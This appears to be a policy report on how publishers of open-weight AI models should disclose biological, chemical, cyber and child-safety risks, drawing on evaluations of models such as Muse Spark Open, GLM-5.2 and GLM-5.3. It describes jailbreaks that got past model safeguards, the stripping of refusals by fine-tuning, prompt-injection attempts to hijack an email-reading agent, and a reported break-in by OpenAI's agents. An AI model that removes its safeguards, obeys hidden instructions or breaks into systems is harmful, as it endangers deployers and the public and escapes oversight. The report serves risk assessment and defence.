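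Meta's policy on releasing weights changed during the year. When Muse Spark launched in April, Fortune (2026) noted that Meta was keeping the model in-house, at least for the moment, although people could download its earlier models. In August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that more open releases would follow. SiliconANGLE reported that Meta's board would gain the power to define safety criteria for evaluating models. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* named an open version of Muse Spark 1.2 as the next release.

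That version came out on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it has 816 billion parameters, and two high-end Mac Studios can run it. It is based on Muse Spark 1.2, with extra safety training for use outside Meta's controls, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports Meta's claim that the model passed release criteria derived from its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework".

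Anyone with the weights can remove the extra safety training, so the rating before safeguards is the better starting point for an open release. Even that rating may be too low, because Meta reached it for the original Muse Spark without worst-case fine-tuning.

Muse Spark Open could still have passed for good reasons. Meta may have found that version 1.2 falls below the high-risk threshold, since Meta's earlier ratings reflected uncertainty as well as proven danger. It may have removed hazardous knowledge from the model. Or it may have judged that the release adds little, because an open-weight model had already roughly matched Muse Spark on the bottleneck tasks. Each reason would need different evidence. The last would also conflict with the framework Meta used for Muse Spark, which excludes general-purpose AI from its baseline. A disclosure should state which reason applies and include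 the scores behind it, because a deployer or regulator can't check the decision from "passed our criteria" alone.

### Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data

If users can remove a model's refusals after release, a publisher can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data.

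Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for a list of terms associated with hazardous biology. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small language model then estimated whether each remaining document contained knowledge the researchers wanted to exclude. This took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word search flagged, about 8% of the main training set.

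On a version of the biology test that hid the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of ability outside biology on standard benchmarks. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring back the hazardous knowledge, so this safeguard should also survive the kind of fine-tuning that accidentally weakens refusals.

The filtered models also resisted deliberate attempts to restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose protections were added after pretraining.

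The computing needed is still a small obstacle, since each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to find. Creating WMDP and its accompanying data cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous data could be much harder to assemble. Nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need, so a publisher shouldn't present filtering as permanent protection.

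A more basic weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use facts it is given. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then gave their own models each question along with the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well, though they lacked the facts themselves. A filtered model with a search tool would be able to use what it found in the same way. Someone who can find the right paper has less need of the model, but the model may still help a beginner understand the paper or combine it with others.

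Adding circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts how a model processes hazardous material internally, made the models much worse at using the supplied text. But when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with supplied text, every defence they tried failed. A publisher that relies on filtering should therefore test its model with relevant documents in the prompt, both before and after fine-tuning.

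OpenAI also filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data, but Casper and colleagues report that the filter was ineffective. They suggest that the details of the filter matter. In the studies they reviewed, removing whole scientific fields worked better than removing niche topics. Filtering did little to stop general behaviour such as toxic language, which doesn't depend on precise facts.

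Evidence on filtering from the largest models in 2026 is mostly indirect. Meta credits Muse Spark's strong refusals partly to filtering its pretraining data. Yet the version without safety training still answered 88.4% of WMDP's biology questions and 85.6% of its chemistry questions correctly, and Meta still rated the model high-risk. Meta may have filtered more dangerous material than these harmless questions cover, but the filter clearly didn't keep the model from learning about the field. DETER, the newer method that suppresses hazardous learning during pretraining, worked better on larger models, which gives some reason to expect better results. For now, the strong evidence for filtering comes from a fairly small, text-only model that was never trained as a chatbot, so a publisher of a much larger model has to show that its own filter worked.

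### Chemistry needs its own entry

Most of this evidence concerns biology. Hong and colleagues ran a biology trial, O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology texts, and OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss covered biology but not chemistry. Meta's tests of Muse Spark's general scientific ability included several on virology, molecular biology and genetic design, but only one on chemistry, the 408 WMDP questions. Meta believes the abilities it measured in biology probably carry over to chemical agents. This is an assumption, though it may be right for general skills such as following a procedure.

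Meta's own bottleneck tasks show that a biology score can't stand in for a chemistry score. Muse Spark did better than the strongest open-weight model in chemistry and slightly worse in biology. The second open-weight model reached the lower threshold on a quarter of the biological tasks and none of the chemical ones. The numbers are small and several of the chemical tasks shared a format, so the exact gaps mean little, but they are large enough to support this conclusion.

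Refusal rates can also differ between biology and chemistry. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 refused 21.2% of the BioTIER prompts but 86.6% of those in Meta's chemical weapons test. The chemical prompts may have been more obviously harmful, but an average of about 54% would still have misled a deployer about both domains.

The bottlenecks for chemical and biological weapons have different causes. A chemical attacker has to make or obtain the whole quantity, whereas living agents can multiply. Meta divided its chemical tasks into synthesis, purification, manufacture and formulation, while its biological tasks covered acquisition, production, delivery and release.

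Meta had separate chemical and biological scores for Muse Spark but gave the model one rating for "Chemical and/or Biological risks". A combined rating makes sense for a launch decision, because high risk in either domain is enough to require safeguards. It is less useful in a disclosure, because readers can't tell whether the model crossed the threshold in biology, chemistry or both.

### What to disclose in each domain

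A publisher of a capable general-purpose model should report at least the following.

| What to report | Biology | Chemistry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability without refusals | Knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting scores, beside the best comparable open model | Knowledge scores and at least one practical test, beside the best open model in chemistry |
| Worst-case fine-tuning | Results after training on biological data | Results after training on chemical data, or a statement that the publisher did not try it |
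| Bottlenecks | Number of tasks passed in acquisition, production, delivery and release | Number of tasks passed in synthesis, purification, manufacture and formulation |
| Evidence from people | Expert review and any uplift trial, with the models and dates | Expert review, and a statement that biology trials don't cover chemistry |
| Data filtering | Topics and share of documents removed, with results after fine-tuning and with documents supplied | The same for chemistry, or a statement that the filter did not cover it |
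| Rating | Before and after safeguards, with the deployment and attackers assumed | A separate rating on the same terms |

The publisher should withhold the questions, the model's answers, the names of chemical and biological agents, and the exact steps where the model helped. This still leaves plenty to publish. Meta's report, for example, gives the number of successful tasks at each stage without revealing their content, and describes the grading method. The publisher can give the sensitive details to a government body or a trusted evaluator.

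Small publishers can't run a laboratory trial and may not be able to hire weapons experts, but they can run the WMDP biology and chemistry questions on a copy of the model with refusals removed and compare its scores with those of existing open models. If the scores in a domain are close to chance, a short entry is enough. If they are close to those of the strongest open models, the publisher needs a troubleshooting test and an outside specialist in that domain before it releases the weights.

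## Reporting cyber risk

Cyber results involve less guesswork than biological or chemical ones, because a publisher can let a model attack a copy of a real program but can't let it build a biological weapon to find out whether it would work. However, cyber results go out of date sooner, and they are harder to interpret because the skills that help an attacker also help defenders and ordinary programmers.

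### Why cyber needs a different kind of entry

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, used one of these direct tests, ExploitBench, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). ExploitBench covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The score rises with the amount of control the exploit gains, so no expert has to estimate how useful an answer would be to a criminal.

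Some automatic scores measure real harm less directly. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that in the paper behind CyberGym, another popular test, people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine new flaws.

Filtering the training data, the most durable defence in biology, is less practical for cyber. A publisher can remove virology papers and still have a good programming assistant, but removing what a model needs to understand software flaws would also remove much of what it needs to write and repair software. Filtering works by withholding facts, and an attacker can usually supply the relevant ones by giving the model the program and the patch, as ExploitBench does.

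Much of the cyber skill also comes from training after pretraining. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from later training. Its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai calls the cyber ability "emergent", but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company deliberately had the model practise cyber tasks. A publisher chooses whether to include such practice and should disclose that choice.

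Defences change quickly too. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so a flaw that a model could exploit one month may be gone the next. Better agent software can also make the same model more capable. An estimate of cyber risk can therefore become too high or too low without any change to the weights.

### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 without publishing any cyber scores. CAISI finished its assessment of the model on 8 July. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. A test through Z.ai's hosted service could have included filters that a downloaded copy doesn't have.

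The table shows the results for ExploitBench and for a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

| Model | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI tested the three closed models with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off, so their scores reflect more capability than an ordinary customer could get from them. Overall, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release and about level with Claude Opus 4.6, from February.

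GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on the type of request. It refused most of the 30 requests that CAISI wrote with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, where it had to develop an exploit step by step with tools. Nothing in the wording of those tasks suggested criminal intent, and a real attacker could word requests the same way.

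According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. These results appear to conflict with those from CAISI's 30 requests, most likely because SaferAI's tasks had no openly malicious purpose. If a publisher averaged refusals across the two kinds of request, the resulting rate would not describe either kind.

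CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its safety tuning removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse. This may matter little for the exploit tasks, since the model did not refuse any of them. A bigger gap is that CAISI did not test the effect of more specialist training. Within about two months, Z.ai had more than doubled the ExploitBench score by training the same base model further, and another organisation with similar resources might have done much the same with the public weights. But extra cyber training added little to gpt-oss, so publishers can't assume that either result applies to their own model.

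CAISI also tested the danger to deployers. If a company lets a model read its email and act on it, an attacker can hide instructions in a message to try to hijack the model. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. The model also seemed to withstand custom attacks better than other open-weight models, though less well than the closed US models. Deployers need this result even if nobody uses the model to attack others.

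### How far open models lag behind

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models lag the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025. AISI matched each open model with earlier closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases.

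The low end of the range comes from 70 short tasks that each tested a specific skill, on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6. The high end comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On one network, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used few networks. AISI also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models.

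Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag vary similarly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a combined index from the research group Epoch AI. NIST estimated a lag of about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

| Open model | Who estimated the lag | Basis | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
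| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | NIST | Its own cyber assessment | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |

A publisher that quotes a lag should therefore name the test. Defenders can still use the figure to estimate roughly how long they have before people can download abilities that only closed models have today. Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026 with a large jump in cyber ability, and AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat that jump. On one test, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in under five months. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, as reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back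 in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

An open-weight model that matches a closed model on one test may still trail it on others. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment.

Price also affects the risk. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. An attacker with a fixed budget can make many more attempts with the cheaper models, which partly compensates for a lower success rate.

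### GLM-5.3 as a case of staged release

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and the reported dates differ mainly because "release" refers to different events. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* gives 14 August 2026, the day Z.ai announced the model and opened it to users of its hosted service and coding products. The Straits Times describes an August launch after a two-week delay, which matches only the release of the weights. On 18 August, noze noted that the weights were not yet public. Z.ai had promised them in about two weeks, and they appeared in August, so they must have become public around the 28th.

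| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3, publishes its cyber scores and opens hosted access |
| 14 to about 28 August | Selected security partners test the model while Z.ai holds back the weights |
| About 28 August | Anyone can download the weights |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its tests |

Accounts also differ on who could use the model during those two weeks. Axios reports that only selected security partners had access, which conflicts with the hosted launch on 14 August. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai restricted the sensitive exploit features to vetted partners, which could explain the conflict. Ordinary customers probably had the rest of the model from the first day.

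At the announcement, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's cyber skills had grown faster than expected and acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. Z.ai also reported that its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and it set up a public ledger to track them. It had made only 53 of the flaws public because it was still notifying the affected projects.

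The model page published with the weights gives scores for three cyber tests, along with the agent software, time limits and internet access used in each, so other people can repeat the tests. The page reports no refusal rates, no findings from the two weeks of safety evaluation and no results for a copy of the model without refusals. It therefore gives good evidence that the model is capable, but almost none about what the delay achieved.

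Outside tests soon supplied some of the missing information. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models. But Irregular also saw no refusals on its offensive tasks, and CAISI independently rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers also made a version of the model that did not refuse requests and could still do most of its normal tasks. All of these results came out after the weights were public, too late to affect the release.

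Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights. Concordia AI isn't a neutral observer, since it wrote its risk framework for open-weight models with Z.ai, but the delay did set a precedent. Two weeks was still a short delay, because 2,383 of the flaws in Z.ai's ledger were not yet public on the day of the announcement. The maintainers of some projects may have had only days to act before others could use the same model to search for the same flaws.

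*The Batch*'s article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable models for exploits. The two companies can keep this requirement for as long as they like, but a publisher of open weights can give defenders only one period of advance notice. The length of that period and how defenders use it therefore matter a great deal.

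### Whether defenders gain or lose

In the clearest example of a benefit, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 itself to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after closed models refused to help. SaferAI saw the model's lack of refusals as a danger, but this was why it was useful to Hugging Face. According to CBS News, the companies that defended open weights in July similarly argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks.

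Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Both can be right about different defenders. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who can set up a new model during an incident, while a hospital may be waiting for a supplier to approve an update.

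Software projects often publish the code for a security fix before the fix reaches users, which gives attackers a chance to work out the flaw. Epoch AI tested this risk in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. In an isolated test environment, the model compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole project cost more than $100,000. No provider's safeguards stopped the researchers.

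The same approach failed against Chrome after spending about another $100,000. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall. They told Mozilla about an unpublished flaw that the latest attacks had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. They recommend shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

That autumn also brought a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, including flaws in GitLab, that people began calling "Black October". Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, discusses the disclosures in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had been open-weight. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, there was "little public evidence that much has changed".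 By 30 October, responders were under strain and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had had a major security incident. Lambert largely stood by the earlier argument but was nervous about it.

No public investigation appears to have traced the damage from Black October to an open-weight model. Many of the disclosures were also partly good news, because somebody had found a flaw and could fix it. In a separate case that comes closer to such a link, Axios reported in August that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But open-source agent software can run on a closed model, so this description doesn't establish which kind of model the agents used.

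The lack of attacks traced to a model is weak evidence that the model is safe, because investigators may see what an attack did without learning which model the attacker used. If nobody has publicly tied a publisher's model to an attack, the publisher should say so, but should not present this as a finding that no attacker has used the model.

### What to disclose

A cyber entry should report how well the model uses tools to carry out long tasks (agentic results), as well as how well it answers questions. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same 32-step network attack. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. This result is far more useful to a network defender than a quiz score. The defender also needs to know that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model started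 with access to it. As in the other domains, the publisher should give results for a copy without refusals and after specialist training, alongside those of the best existing open model.

A report should list the agent software, internet access, number of attempts, time or token limit and approximate cost beside every score. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in early July, while its joint assessment with AISI gave the same model 24%. That difference is larger than the margin of error in the first report. Time matters even more. On ExploitGym, another test of exploit development, Z.ai found that Kimi K3 completed 36 tasks with a two-hour limit and 70 with a six-hour limit. These limits were adjusted for each model's speed.

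The publisher should report refusals separately for openly malicious requests, offensive tasks with no stated purpose, and clearly defensive work. Refusals of defensive work matter because a hospital or software company choosing a model needs to know whether it will help them respond to a break-in. If the released model refuses openly malicious requests but helps with offensive tasks that have no stated purpose, as GLM-5.2 did, the publisher should say so plainly rather than describe its safeguards as strong.

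The publisher should also describe the notice it gave defenders, including which kinds of organisation tested the model early, when they got access and how long that was before the weights became public. It can also give the number of flaws it reported and how many the maintainers had fixed by the release date, without identifying any that remain unfixed. Publishers can't count on a government to arrange this notice. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models doesn't yet cover open ones.

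Finally, the entry should give a date after which the publisher or the reader should redo the estimate. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, task length grows by more than half in three months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. The baseline for marginal risk changes even sooner. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model in cybersecurity for about six weeks before Kimi K3 overtook it, and GLM-5.3 overtook Kimi K3 about a month later. Three months is therefore a reasonable maximum time between estimates, and a clearly stronger open model or a major improvement in agent software should trigger a new one earlier.

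## Reporting child-safety risk

A publisher can't directly test whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the way it can test cyber risk by letting the model attack a copy of a real program. Making or holding CSAM is a crime in many countries, even for a safety test. The child-safety entry therefore has to rely on what the model was trained on, indirect tests and evidence of how offenders use similar models.

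### Four harms under one label

"Child safety" in a model card can refer to at least four harms, which involve different kinds of model and different people.

| Harm | Modalities that enable it | Version of the model that matters most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic CSAM | Image and video output, including editing of uploaded photos; audio adds realism | A copy altered to produce it |
| Sexualised text about minors | Text and speech | The released model and a copy without refusals |
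| Help with grooming or extortion | Text for messages, images for fake profiles and threats, cloned voices | A copy without refusals |
| Unsafe conversation with a child | Text and speech | The released model, and versions that deployers have fine-tuned or given a persona |

Refusal rates are much more informative about the last harm in the table than about weapons risk. A child using a homework app talks to whatever model the deployer installed and has no reason to strip its safeguards, so the danger is that the unmodified model behaves badly. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a test in which a chatbot on Character.AI flattered a tester posing as a 15-year-old girl and asked about her sexual experience.

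Extortion often combines images and text. *Generative AI (GAI)*, from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), describes cases in which a child refused to send a nude image, so the offender made a fake one and used it as blackmail. A text model can't make that image, but it could write the messages. Its publisher can therefore leave image generation out of the risk report, but still needs to cover extortion.

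### What IWF and NCMEC have found

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity with legal permission to view and assess CSAM. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The IWF placed 65% of those 2025 videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI.

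The total rose by only 14%, according to IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026), which implies that the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025. But Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that IWF assessed 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025. These swings may partly reflect where analysts look. The counts are also minimums, because IWF can't see images that people make and keep on their own computers.

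The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from companies and the public. Reports with some link to generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025, but most of them did not concern AI-generated material.

| Type of report, 2025 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Submitted by Amazon's AI services after checks of training data | About 1.1 million |
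| CSAM that other companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |
| Link to AI, but too little information to classify | Over 133,000 |

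Amazon had compared its training data with a database of known CSAM. A post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society quotes the company as saying that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Without Amazon's reports, the AI-related total is about 400,000, or roughly 2% of the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received that year.

Even the corrected total is poor evidence about open-weight models. Companies can report only what they see on their own services, and they can't see what someone does with a model on a home computer. NCMEC's figures are better evidence of how people misuse hosted tools. The largest group of classified user reports involved existing files, which suggests that a publisher should say whether its model can edit uploaded pictures as well as create new ones.

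NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. These offenders often had direct access to the child. In the UK, children made 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that these images may not all have come from AI.

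### The role of altered open image models

The evidence linking open-weight models to AI-generated CSAM is much stronger than the evidence linking them to biological or cyber attacks. The IWF calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders who make this material. Casper and colleagues describe altered open-weight image models as the most common tools for making it.

Offenders usually fine-tune an ordinary image model. They can store the change in a small add-on file that is easy to share and works offline. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 such custom models on one dark web forum, some of which generated the likeness of identified victims of abuse. Some forums tell members not to use hosted services, because a company could trace them.

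Hosted models also carry this risk. In January 2026, an offender posted 16 images and said they came from Grok Imagine, a hosted tool from xAI. The IWF judged three of them criminal but couldn't verify their source. Hosted tools take less technical skill to use, but open models give offenders privacy and control.

With so many altered models already in circulation, one more image model of ordinary quality may add little risk. A model could add more risk if it produces more realistic video, runs on cheaper hardware or matches a person's likeness more closely than existing open models do. A publisher can lawfully compare its model with existing ones on all three, using harmless pictures of adults. The jump in abuse videos came in a year that Casper and colleagues call a major one for open video models, but the timing alone doesn't prove that those models caused it.

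People also alter open text models to remove their refusals, and such copies may write sexual text about children.

### What happened with LAION-5B

In 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to captioned images. Developers trained early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model, on parts of it. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries in the dataset suspected of linking to CSAM. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

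Thiel relied mainly on hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each image with fingerprints of known abuse images. This let him search without viewing the images. LAION-5B contained links to images, so anyone who had downloaded those images probably held illegal files without knowing it.

LAION withdrew the LAION-5B dataset. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of the IWF and other child-protection groups. The same month, the AI company Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face. Neither step affected the copies people already had.

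The suspected entries made up less than one in a million, so removing them before training would probably not have stopped the resulting models from producing CSAM. IWF explains that a model that has learned the concepts of a child and of sexual activity can combine them. Removing abuse images from training data still matters, because every copy harms the person in it and training on them could make a model better at reproducing them. But readers can't infer what a model can produce from a developer's statement that it removed all known CSAM from the data.

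### Training-side measures and how long they last

Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, and All Tech Is Human published Safety by Design principles for generative AI in 2024. The two groups ask developers to check training data for child sexual abuse material, and to remove and report any they find. They also recommend keeping images of children separate from adult sexual content, so that a model is less likely to combine the two. Companies including Amazon have committed to the principles.

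| Measure | What it does | How durable it is after release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash matching of training data | Removes copies of known abuse images | The original weights never learn from those images, but anyone can add others by fine-tuning |
| Wider dataset cleaning | Removes risky websites and suspected new material | The same |
| Separating sexual content from images of children | Leaves the model with one of the two concepts, or a weaker link between them | Survives ordinary use, but fine-tuning may restore what is missing |
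| Hash matching and filters on prompts or outputs | Blocks known images and recognisable requests | Anyone running the weights can switch it off |

Hash matching only recognises images that someone has already catalogued, so it misses nearly every newly generated one. Developers need classifiers or human specialists to find unknown material, and both make mistakes. Casper and colleagues add that developers commonly block websites with a lot of adult content but have no standard way of doing it.

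The most promising measure for an image model is to separate adult sexual content from images of children in the training data. Excluding adult sexual content altogether is the surest way to do this, but some lawful users will dislike it. A publisher that wants to keep such content could remove images of children instead, but the model would then be poor at generating ordinary family scenes. If the publisher keeps both and relies on labels to separate them, the model may still combine them.

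The good results from filtering biology data probably don't extend to image models. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning because they lacked a large body of technical facts, whereas an image model trained without nudity lacks something much simpler. According to the IWF, people can adapt an image model with few pictures, little skill and ordinary home computers. A publisher should therefore describe separation as a barrier only to casual misuse unless it has evidence that the protection survives fine-tuning.

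Checking the data can also help the police, provided the publisher records where it found each match. Amazon's 1.1 million reports to NCMEC included no actionable information.

### Why the worst case is off limits

UK law has covered realistic computer-made indecent images of children since 1994. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that an indecent image of a child counts as a "pseudo-photograph" if it looks like a photograph, whether or not the child exists. A separate offence covers drawings and other images that don't look like photographs. A company that ran a worst-case test of an image model would commit one of these offences each time the model produced such an image.

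The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the law from images to the tools that make them. It creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition includes programs and electronic information, so it would cover model weights and add-on files. A hosting platform has a defence if it didn't know what a user had stored and if it removed the file promptly after finding out.

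The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026, although some news reports describe it as current law. Publishers should check whether it has since come into force.

The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence won't criminalise AI developers, because it targets people who optimise models for abuse. That should reassure the publisher of a general image model, but it is less reassuring for a publisher running worst-case fine-tuning, which would mean deliberately adapting a model for the forbidden use. The Act has a defence for acts meant to prevent or investigate crime, but the publisher would have to prove it in court.

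Parliament has started to solve this problem. In November 2025 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson presented amendments to protect authorised testers (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Section 111 of the resulting Act lets the government authorise people to test whether a technology can create prohibited material, and give them a defence to the relevant offences. This power took effect on 29 June 2026, but nobody has a defence until ministers make regulations and grant an authorisation. The regulations can impose conditions and fees.

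Current legal limits on testing have restricted even IWF. In 2025 it found AI-generated CSAM on a chatbot website but couldn't test whether the chatbots had made the images, because its legal permission didn't cover such tests.

US law is less uniform. In March 2026, the IWF reported that no federal law explicitly banned CSA image-generators. Prosecutors can charge someone who produces AI-generated CSAM under child abuse laws if it depicts a real child, or under obscenity laws if it is wholly synthetic. One district court has suggested that the Constitution may protect private possession of synthetic material, but not its production. There appears to be no federal counterpart to the UK's planned testing defence, so a US publisher shouldn't assume that a safety purpose protects it.

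### Lawful substitutes

Text-only tests are the easiest to arrange. Testers can send a chat model harmful requests, without asking for images, and record whether it refuses. For an image model, they can disconnect the image generator and check whether the prompt filter recognises such requests. Text-only tests also suit grooming and extortion, where specialists can judge whether an answer would have helped an offender.

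A publisher still needs legal advice on tests that produce only text. It is already an offence in the UK to possess advice on sexually abusing children, and the 2026 Act will extend this to advice on creating abuse images. A person with a legitimate reason has a defence, but the publisher should decide in advance who may read the model's answers and how soon to delete them. It can publish the number of harmful answers without keeping the answers.

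A second approach is to test the component concepts separately. One set of prompts checks whether an image model can produce sexual content with people who are unmistakably adults, and another checks whether it can produce realistic children in everyday scenes. Testers never combine the two, and they stop and take legal advice if the model combines them unprompted.

If the model can generate both adult sexual content and images of children, the publisher should assume that an altered copy could produce CSAM. If it can generate only one, the risk from the released version is lower, but the result doesn't show how easily fine-tuning could add the other. Some publishers could lawfully measure part of this. But if the training data contains no images of children, a test on adult material can't show how easily fine-tuning could add the ability to depict them, and the publisher should say that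 this remains unknown.

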